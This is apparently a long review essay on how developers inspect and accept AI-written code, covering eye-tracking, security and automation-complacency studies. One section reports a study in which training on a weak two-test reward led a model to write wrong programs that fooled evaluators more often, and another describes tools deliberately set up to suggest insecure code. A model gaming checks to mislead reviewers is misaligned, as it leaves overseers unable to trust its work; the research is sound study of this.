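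Al Madi suggests this may be a sign of automation bias, and saw some participants accept suggestions with little or no inspection. But the students also produced more code with Copilot, about 19 lines compared with 11 when typing and 15 when watching in the same amount of time, so they may have spread a similar amount of attention over more code. The averages also cover whole sessions, including code the students typed themselves, and Al Madi did not count the faults they missed.

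For *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 beginners solve a C++ exercise with Copilot and ChatGPT. They overlaid each student's gaze on a screen recording to see what the student was looking at when they spoke or acted. All but one student finished. Some used the tools to write code they already had in mind and ignored unhelpful suggestions. Wrong suggestions misled others, who overestimated how well they had done. The recordings show that looking at a suggestion doesn't keep students from being misled if they can't judge it, though they don't provide a rate of missed faults.

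Two studies from 2026 also recorded brain activity with EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 students in Italy and Denmark coding with and without AI. The number and average length of fixations did not differ significantly. With AI, a brain-wave ratio that rises with mental effort was lower during the first task, and students blinked more during the second. Burelli and colleagues interpret both as signs of reduced mental engagement. However, neither effect was significant in both tasks, and less effort could also mean the work was easier.

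In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had eleven students each spend 20 minutes with Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, and 20 minutes with a Cursor agent, which edited the files itself. The researchers used screen recordings to classify what the students checked between prompts. Students opened the code in about a third of these intervals with the agent, compared with 62% to 73% with the chat tool. They looked at the running application in 83% of intervals with the agent and 47% with the chat tool. With the agent, they most often went from the prompt to the application without reading either the code or the agent's account of its changes.

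Part of this difference comes from the tools, because students have to open the code to apply a chat tool's change. Even so, the students mostly judged the agent's work by whether the application behaved as expected, and didn't make up for reading less by checking the code another way. Their EEG readings suggested more mental effort with the agent than with the chat tool. This doesn't contradict Burelli and colleagues, who compared AI with no AI. Both sets of readings are indirect.

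### Why some studies find more attention and others less

| Study | Comparison | Change in looking | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | Identical code, with or without an AI label | Longer with the label | Not scored |
| Tang and colleagues | Identical Copilot code, with or without being told its origin | Longer when told | More bugs repaired when told |
| Bertram and colleagues | Identical patches, labelled as a machine's or a person's | Same total, but moved from code to tests | No significant difference in accuracy |
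| Al Madi | Copilot or a human partner | Less per token with Copilot | Not counted |
| Burelli and colleagues | Coding with or without AI | No significant difference in fixations | Not counted |
| Schutz and colleagues | Agent or chat tool | Code opened less often with the agent | Not counted |

The studies in the top three rows keep the code the same and change what people believe about it, while those in the bottom three change how people work. The results are compatible because believing that AI wrote the code can make a reviewer look longer, while working with an AI tool leaves people with more code and less need to open it. Al Madi's participants knew which code came from Copilot, but they did not look at it more closely than at code they had written with a partner. Whether examining the code is the task seems to matter more than knowing that AI wrote it.

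An AI label therefore probably helps most when a reviewer would otherwise assume that a person wrote the code, as most of the uninformed participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment did. A developer who has just asked an agent for a change learns nothing from a label saying that AI made it. In a project where AI writes nearly everything, labels also wouldn't help reviewers decide which code needs more attention.

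People also behave differently when researchers are watching. Al Madi's participants rested their heads on a chin support, and Khojah and colleagues had a researcher sitting in the room, facing away. Being watched probably makes people more careful in every condition, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute reading times. But it could also exaggerate the effect of a label. Khojah and colleagues did not mention AI in their invitations, but before the reviews began they described a company policy requiring labels on AI code. Reviewers could easily have guessed that the labelled segments were the ones that mattered.

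Laboratory tasks also remove some of the usual reasons for not reading code. The files in Khojah and colleagues' experiment were short, averaging about 77 lines, and had no tests that a reviewer could rely on instead of reading the code. Tang and colleagues asked people to repair code, which implied that it had a fault. At work, a developer has to suspect a fault before looking for one, and may have a deadline and several other changes to review.

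### Does longer looking find more faults?

Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues, which found that people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs. Looking longer may have helped them find the bugs, but someone who spots a bug will also probably keep looking at it to work out what is wrong. According to Bertram and colleagues, earlier eye-tracking studies found that scanning all of the code before focusing on one part helped students, so where people look may matter as well as how long they look.

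In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the group that spent 23% longer looking also repaired more bugs, but it differed in several other ways. Across individuals, the ratio of time looking at code to time looking at comments was only very weakly correlated with repairs (0.10). Burelli and colleagues tested whether bodily signals were linked to how correct the finished programs were. They highlight a link with skin conductance, a measure of arousal, that appeared only when students worked without AI.

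People also don't necessarily slow down when code is wrong. In a 2024 eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues, as described by Khojah and colleagues, total review time didn't depend on whether the code was logically correct, but people fixated for less time on code that avoided deep nesting. If reading time depends on how tidy code is, people will often spend less time on AI code because it is clean, even when it is wrong. A label can make them look seconds longer, but they still have to think of the input that would make the code fail.

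## How often do people accept wrong code because it looks right?

In experiments, people often accept wrong code. Students accepted between about 30% and 48% of wrong programs after a ten-minute check, and most professionals whose tool suggested insecure code kept the suggestions. It is much less clear how many of these errors happened because the code looked right. Participants were also short of time, working on hard problems or unaware of the relevant security rules. In two experiments, they accepted more wrong code when it was harder to follow, which would be surprising if they were misled mainly by how clean the code looked.

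### What practitioners and Spinellis think happens

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from what developers write about code review in blogs and on Reddit. They had a language model label the themes in 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026, then worked out by hand how those themes might affect each other. They propose that reviewers look less closely at code that looks polished, and so find fewer of its faults. They also propose that AI code is hard to judge because no human author formed an intention behind it. The reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to do, and may have nothing to check their answer against.

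A reviewer who expects mistakes probably reads more slowly and catches more of them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this scepticism can compensate for the effect of code looking right. They think developers become more sceptical when they notice that the same tool gives different results between runs.

Polished code could mislead reviewers by making them pay less attention, or by making faults harder to notice even when they pay close attention. The proposition covers only the first effect, though some of the developers quoted describe the second. Telling people to read more carefully would help with inattention but might do little about faults that are hard to notice.

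Agarwal and colleagues' theory is based on opinion, and they describe it as proposed, not validated. People who write about AI and code review are often early adopters, some of them sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. Developers also can't report faults that they and everyone else missed, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often they accept wrong code because it looks right.

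In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that writing code by hand tests a programmer's understanding, because someone who doesn't understand an unfamiliar system usually can't make a difficult change to it. When an AI-written change has already passed the automated tests, nothing similar stops a reviewer who only thinks they understand it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines, and Spinellis expects the same to be true of code. The argument includes no data from code review.

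Spinellis's claim that faults in AI code are harder to spot than human slips depends partly on how much the two differ. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing bug-prone code and found that 44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to historical ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes mixed findings from earlier work. Fan and colleagues found that code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, shared common mistakes with human code, while Tambon and colleagues identified ten bug patterns that differ from those in human code.

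So many AI faults, at least from older models, are mistakes a person might have made. They could still be hard to spot, since historical bugs are ones that someone let into a project. But some of the symptoms Fan and colleagues found, such as duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions, make code look worse and might make a reviewer more careful.

### Training a model to pass a quick check

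*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters miss some errors, the model can learn to make errors of that kind, which raises its ratings without making its answers more accurate.

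For programs, Wen and colleagues used a small coding model and problems that each came with about 34 tests. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests per program. The reward correlated with an evaluator's verdict almost as strongly (0.59) as another evaluator's verdict did (0.63).

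Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
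|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

The share of programs that the evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model's training, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The false acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs (p = 0.049).

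The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they had not become careless. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The wrong programs written after training also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

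The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on testing, the check that training had taught the model to pass. The experiment therefore shows that a weak test can mislead people, much as testing the version function only on "1.2" and "1.9" would. It doesn't show that polished code misleads them, because the programs had become less polished.

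Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding full correctness instead of passing the two easiest tests. More of its programs were correct, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The weak reward therefore probably caused the problem, rather than RLHF in general.

In a second experiment, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Appearance probably mattered more here. Training raised the false acceptance rate from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its invented evidence more convincing. However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. Evaluators had only three minutes, so they had little choice but to judge many arguments by how they sounded.

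Time may have limited the programming evaluators too, since they used more than nine of their ten minutes on average. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results don't show how many more faults people would find with an hour. The model was also much smaller than current coding models, and the problems were self-contained puzzles. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often developers accept wrong code at work, but the same problem could occur wherever developers train a model on checks that miss errors.

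### Judging correct and incorrect changes

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of a later experiment that is closer to ordinary code review and has a much larger sample. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Some of the revisions were incorrect, and the researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

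The experiment found no label effect, which is hard to reconcile with what developers say about themselves. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones, while 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If still uncertain about a change, 43.9% said they would block approval when it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% when it was human-written. If people acted on this scepticism whenever they saw an AI label, they should have accepted fewer of the labelled revisions in the experiment.

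Developers may be less sceptical in practice than they believe. A label on a short revision may also affect them less than a real pull request, where they know who submitted the code and will have to live with the result. In Tang and colleagues' small experiment, the people who knew that Copilot had written the code repaired more bugs, though they were not deciding whether to accept it. So there is some evidence that scepticism can offset the effect of code looking right, but not that an AI label alone is enough to make people sceptical.

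The survey also asked what evidence is enough to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% of respondents chose reasoning through critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written. Like testing, this reasoning catches a fault only if the reviewer thinks of a case that exposes it.

The finding about complexity fits with that of Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators also accepted more wrong code when it was harder to follow. Many reviewers seem to accept changes they can't follow instead of rejecting them for that reason. If so, tidy code could sometimes protect against errors, because its faults are easier to find. Polish could still make people less careful, since complex code can also look professional and neither experiment varied polish while keeping the difficulty the same.

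### Insecure code that works

Security flaws are a useful test because insecure code usually does what the developer asked for and passes ordinary tests. The weakness matters only when somebody attacks it. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates don't describe current tools. The experiments are still informative about how people respond to suggestions that work but are unsafe.

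In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Most of the participants were students. All of them could search the web, and 33 also had an assistant based on Codex.

| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
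| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files from one permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The remaining task, in C, showed no large difference in security. The clearest result was for encryption, where 17 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code the researchers classed as insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for people's backgrounds, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution. That estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

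One of the individual results is also doubtful. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group left the database open to attack, compared with 7% of the unassisted group, and that the difference was significant. But their results table gives 21% for the unassisted group, which fits better with the figures for the remaining categories and would mean the difference was no longer significant.

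On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who had written insecure code trusted it more than those who had written secure code did (an average of 4.0 compared with 1.5 on the file task). Trust may have led them to check less, or people who knew little about security may have been more likely both to trust the assistant and to miss its mistakes.

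Looks can't account for all the errors, because one participant tested insecure code before submitting it. The assistant's code for signing messages had a security flaw and also lacked a line for loading a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it once they passed, but the tests could not have revealed the security flaw.

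Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found that AI suggestions did little or no harm to security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, and half of the students received suggestions from a Codex model. The assisted students' code averaged fewer severe security bugs per line, by up to 22% depending on the measure. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 10%. They could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the tests narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Summaries of the study often misreport this tolerance as a finding that bugs increased by at most 10%.

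Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted students' bugs came from. Accepted suggestions, including those the students had edited, made up 34% of their code and contained 36% of the bugs. Code the students wrote themselves made up 60% and contained 63% of the bugs. The suggestions they kept were therefore about as buggy as their own code.

The researchers counted how often the tool suggested one serious bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The tool suggested the bug 230 times to the 24 assisted students whose final code contained it, and they accepted it 53 times, or 23%. This low rate is weak evidence that students recognized the bug, because people ignore most completions just by continuing to type, and one student accounted for 69 of the suggestions. For 17 of the 24 students, the bug appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their code.

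Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Perry and colleagues' participants spent 11 to 14 minutes on most tasks, while Sandoval and colleagues' participants had two weeks. The assistant in the first experiment could supply a whole solution, while the one in the second offered short completions. The programming language may also matter, since Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task.

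### When a tool suggests unsafe code

In those experiments, only some of the suggestions were unsafe. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested developers with tools set up to suggest unsafe code, without telling them. The 30 participants were professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten used a tool that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The table shows how many developers had each weakness in their final code, with the share who took it from the tool in brackets.

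| Weakness | Code from a description | Completions | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Between 70% and 90% of the developers who could generate code by describing it used the unsafe suggestion. Most skimmed it before accepting it, and four just copied it and checked whether it met the task's requirements. Two of those four were security specialists. As a group, the specialists were not reliably better than the other developers at avoiding the weaknesses.

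The database query result suggests that the AI tool and the look of its code aren't to blame for all the wrong code people accept. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote a query with the same weakness. People who don't know about a weakness, or don't think of it, will accept code that contains it whether the code is neat or untidy.

The developers without an AI tool did better on the other tasks because they started with better code, not because they checked it more carefully. Most looked for examples online, and four started from the same web page, whose example happened to use a safe key and mode. Eight wrote safe code for the system command because they left a setting at its default, without considering what it did. They too mostly judged code by whether it worked. In terms of the earlier formula, the tool seems to have raised the share of wrong code at the start, with no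 clear effect on people's ability to reject it.

The completion tool may have led to fewer errors for a similar reason. Most people using it began with a web search and copied or retyped what they found, so they often either never saw the unsafe suggestion or ignored it because they already knew what to write. One developer using the tool that generates code from a description avoided it in the last task, after noticing that starting with its suggestion made it hard to think of alternatives.

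Developers using newer tools still pay little attention to security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes 44 professional developers who worked both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, particularly on harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. Although the developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, only a few considered it when using Copilot, and many did not realise that their final code was insecure.

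### Separating looks from other causes

These experiments can show what made people accept or write more wrong code, but each changed something other than the code's appearance, or changed several things at once.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect on errors | Other explanations besides looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Training on two easy tests | More wrong programs accepted | Code harder to read; faults that simple tests miss; time limit |
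| Singh and colleagues | Complexity and author label | More wrong revisions accepted when complex; no clear label effect | Difficulty |
| Perry and colleagues | Access to an AI assistant | More insecure code on most tasks | Less use of other sources; lack of security knowledge |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Access to AI completions | No clear increase in severe bugs | Not applicable |
| Oh and colleagues | Type of tool, with unsafe suggestions | More insecure code on three of four measures with code from a description | Worse starting code; lack of knowledge; haste |

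There is good causal evidence that training a model to pass a weak check can make its wrong programs more convincing, and that complexity makes reviewers accept more wrong changes. There is fairly good evidence that people often keep suggestions that work but are unsafe. The evidence that AI assistance makes code less secure overall is more mixed, because the effect depends on the task, the tool and what people would otherwise have used.

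The idea that a clean appearance itself makes people accept wrong code is still an inference. It is based on the accounts that Agarwal and colleagues collected, and on surveys such as that of Latif and colleagues, in which developers who accept code because it "looks right" also report more bugs. The inference is plausible because a reviewer has less reason to stop at a tidy line than at an odd one, but these sources don't estimate how large the effect is.

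To measure how often people accept wrong code because it looks right, researchers would need to put the same fault in a tidy and an untidy version of the same code and have each person review one version. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) applies this approach to authorship labels. Participants chose between two patches, learned who had supposedly written each one, and chose again between the same patches.

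An experiment on tidiness would also have to include correct code, since tidiness might make people accept more code whether or not it is correct. The reviewers would need to know enough to recognise the fault and have time to look for it. To test Spinellis's claim, researchers would also have to compare faults that models and people actually make in tasks of similar difficulty. None of the experiments in the table included that comparison, so we cannot tell from them whether faults in AI code are harder to find than faults in human code.

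## Is relying on plausibility a mistake or a sensible saving of effort?

Accepting code because it looks right is often sensible when a fault would be easy to fix and a proper check would take a while. It becomes a mistake when the developer underestimates how likely or how serious a fault is. Even when it makes sense for the developer, it can be bad for other people if they bear the consequences of a fault. Experiments with flight simulators and visual searches suggest that people are also more likely to miss faults when faults are rare or the automation seems steady, and not just because they have weighed the effort of checking against the harm a fault could do. Those experiments did not involve code, so only some of their findings are likely to apply to it.

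### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the code contains a fault, d the chance that a check finds a fault that is there, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose that the code has a 5% chance of containing a fault (p), and that a 20-minute check has a 60% chance of finding it (d). If a missed fault would waste 8 hours, the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 480 = 14.4 minutes on average, which is less than it takes, so the developer should skip it. If a missed fault would waste 40 hours, the check saves 72 minutes on average and the developer should do it. The break-even point is a loss of about 11 hours.

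Both p and d refer to the faults that remain after any earlier checks. Running the version function again on single-digit versions would waste even the few seconds it takes, because that check's d for the version fault is zero.

L is an average, which can be far from the typical loss. Suppose that 99 faults in 100 each cause a loss of 4 hours and the other causes a loss of 1,000. If every fault caused a 4-hour loss, the check would save about 7 minutes on average. But the average loss is 14 hours, so the check saves 25 minutes and is worth doing. A developer who had only met the 4-hour faults would conclude that it wasn't. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, describes a similar error on a British railway in 2015. A team had walked back along a line without stopping the trains, and nothing had happened. They assumed nothing would happen after lunch either,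 and had a near miss.

False alarms make checking take longer. If a check flags 10% of correct code and each false alarm takes 30 minutes to resolve, the average check takes almost 3 minutes longer.

The rule also compares only two options, checking the code and accepting it unchecked. Suppose a beginner has a 3% chance of spotting a fault in code that is 20% likely to contain one, with 40 hours at stake. On average, a 20-minute check would save only 14.4 minutes, so it isn't worth doing, but accepting the code would lose 8 hours. The beginner would probably do better to ask someone who knows the subject, or not to use the code at all. The junior developers whom Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed said they followed a similar rule, using AI only where they could verify its work.

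### When someone else pays

A developer who skips a check saves their own time, but if the code is faulty, the loss often falls on a colleague, a customer or whoever maintains the code next year. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and has a 3% chance of preventing a fault that would waste 40 hours, 10 of them the developer's. The check saves the developer 18 minutes on average, which is less than it takes, so skipping it is in their interest. But it also saves everyone else 54 minutes, so the group loses time overall when the developer skips it.

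This may be part of the reason developers neglect security, since the victims of an attack are often users they never meet. Ignorance could produce the same behaviour, though. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the label "complacency" with two possibilities: the person didn't perceive the risk, or they perceived it and were willing to take it. A developer who doesn't know that a database query is open to attack has misjudged p, and information might help. One who knows and merges the code anyway may be bearing too little of L, so more information probably won't help.

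### Whether people respond to costs and stakes

People seem to respond to some of the quantities in the rule. O'Brien and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that people rely on AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes that people solved with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when the AI's answer became easier to check and when people could earn more by being right. If developers behave the same way, tools that make code easier to check could reduce overreliance without developers having to become more conscientious.

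These results show that people adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check the right amount. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which people's reliance on AI depends on how likely the AI seems to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A developer could weigh all three carefully and still choose badly because one of the estimates is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate what language models know, and that the models signal their own uncertainty poorly. Both would make errors seem less likely than they are.

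Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used generative AI. Respondents with more confidence in the tool reported less critical evaluation of its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Respondents also described spending less of their effort on producing work themselves and more on verifying the tool's output and fitting it into the task.

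Checking a tool less is sensible when people are confident in it because it has usually been right on that kind of task, but they are probably checking too little if they are confident because its answers sound authoritative. The survey relied on people's own reports and did not test whether the output was correct, so it can't show which of these explains the link between confidence and scrutiny.

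Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. The less experienced programmers could be right that the tool codes better than they do, but it could still be wrong often. If they think it codes better, they also have little reason to trust their own doubts about its code.

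A sensible decision can still turn out wrong. Under the usual definition, accepting any faulty code is overreliance, even if the developer sensibly skipped a 20-minute check on a throwaway script. A false acceptance rate alone therefore can't show whether developers are saving effort wisely.

### Watching automation that seldom changes

The classic evidence that people monitor automation too little is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulator on a personal computer, while an automated system monitored for malfunctions.

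*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. The screen showed four gauges, and 16 times every ten minutes one of the pointers drifted away from the centre. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

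For some participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions missed by the automation they caught. From the second block onwards, people with variable automation caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the automation stopped working entirely for the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant automation improved but never caught up with the other group.

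Saving effort doesn't explain this result well. Over two blocks, both groups had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block that the automation missed, so people with constant automation had as much reason to watch. Within that group, people who had seven to catch in each block did not detect a significantly different share from those who had two, although people sensibly saving effort would watch more closely when there was more to catch. People with constant automation also didn't do significantly better at tracking or fuel management, so they gained nothing measurable by watching the gauges less. With only 24 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in detection, tracking or fuel management.

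Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of the automation early on, and that its steady performance gives them no reason to revise that view. In the 1993 paper, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Poor detection therefore seems to depend on having other tasks to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that attention plays a central part in both automation complacency and automation bias. In complacency, manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. Automation bias leads people to miss problems an aid fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are susceptible to both, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't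 prevent automation bias. If the same is true of code, telling developers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

### Whether a missed fault proves complacency

Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that missing a malfunction doesn't prove that someone was complacent. A person with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time. Even an ideal monitor, who checked them as often as was worthwhile, would sometimes miss a ten-second fault while looking elsewhere. Only someone who checks less often than this ideal monitor is complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that to call people complacent is "to blame the operator" when the system's design may be at fault.

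The objection applies to the 1992 experiment, which measured whether and how quickly people responded to faults, but not how often they looked at the gauges. Participants also had instructions to focus on tracking and fuel management, though they were still required to catch faults the automation missed. Someone who focused on those two tasks as instructed would have missed some faults.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated what an ideal monitor would do in this kind of simulation and compared it with data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People using constant, highly reliable automation lost more by departing from that strategy, so they were not monitoring optimally. But they became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson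 conclude that this pattern doesn't fit complacency, which should have made them worse.

It is fairly clear that steady automation can lead people to miss more failures, but it is not clear that complacency is the reason. Similarly, a log showing that a developer merged a change without opening the diff would be evidence of complacency only if the likely loss from not checking had justified opening it.

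### Rare faults are easier to miss

The cost rule treats d as fixed, but people may become worse at finding faults as faults become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search displays for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

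Outside the laboratory, too, people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed images of breast cancers into the normal work of mammogram specialists, where cancer is rare. The specialists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game about searching luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

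Eye-tracking studies have found two reasons for these misses. People often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to mind wandering as another reason. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the displays they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The result depends on people's own reports and comes from a particularly dull task.

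Some of the change in people's behaviour is reasonable, since a reviewer who knows that faults are rare should want stronger evidence before rejecting code. The summary of the mammography study describes the effect as probably adaptive in most circumstances, though less so in cancer screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments that tested seven ways to remove the effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on people's answers, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

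Under the cost rule, a fall in d usually matters less than the fall in p that caused it. Between Wolfe and colleagues' two conditions, p falls by a factor of 50 and d falls only from 93% to 70%, which together reduce the value of a check by a factor of about 66. The fall in d can still decide a close case. With p at 1% and 80 hours at stake, a 20-minute check saves an average of 28.8 minutes if d is 60%, but only 19.2 minutes, less than the check takes, if d is 40%.

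If a manual check isn't worth doing because people do it badly, it may be worth replacing with an automated one. A test using versions "1.9" and "1.10" takes a few minutes to write and almost no effort to rerun. It is equally likely to catch the version fault no matter how rarely that fault occurs.

### What better models change

If a better model makes fewer mistakes, p falls and fewer checks are worth doing. With the original figures, lowering p from 5% to 1% raises the break-even loss from about 11 hours to 56.

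But the remaining faults may be harder to see, since agents fix many of the obvious ones before presenting their code. The invented figures below illustrate the possible effect if careful reading finds 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones, while a good test finds 60% of each kind.

| Per 1,000 changes | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 40 | 4 |
| Subtle faults | 10 | 8 |
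| Faults that reading finds | 37 | 4.4 |
| Faults that testing finds | 30 | 7.2 |

With the better model, the number of faults falls by 76%, but the share that reading finds falls from 74% to 37%, and testing replaces reading as the more effective check. If each check takes 20 minutes, reading is worthwhile only when the average fault wastes more than about 76 hours, up from 9. The threshold for testing is 46 hours, up from 11.

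If developers who had always read the code stopped checking it, they would let through 12 faults per 1,000 changes, down from 13. They could reasonably say they were no worse off. But subtle faults may do more harm, since people are likely to find them later. If the developers switched to testing instead, they would let through only about 5.

Better models may also produce larger changes, because developers give them larger tasks. If each function has a 1% chance of a fault, and faults are independent, a change with ten functions has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. That is almost twice the risk for a single function from a model with a 5% fault rate. Checking ten functions also takes longer, so the case for checking any one of them is no stronger than before. But a developer may still spend only 20 minutes on each change, which leaves two minutes per function. Larger changes may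 also be more complex, and developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong revisions of complex code.

How many subtle faults a better model leaves depends on the model and the work people give it. A team could estimate this by recording which check, if any, would have caught each fault that reached its users, since the total number of faults would not be enough.

### How far these findings carry over to code

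The effect of competing tasks probably carries over best to programming. In the simulator, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Al Madi's students, who were busy building a program, looked at each piece of code less with Copilot than with a human partner. The green light that stayed on during a missed malfunction also resembles a passing test suite, which can reassure a developer even when the code has faults the tests don't cover.

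The finding about constant and variable automation fits Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that inconsistent results make developers more sceptical. Coding tools vary more than the simulator's automation did, since they may be excellent at one kind of task and poor at another. This variation should keep some developers alert, but a developer who asks for the same kind of change every day may see only consistent results.

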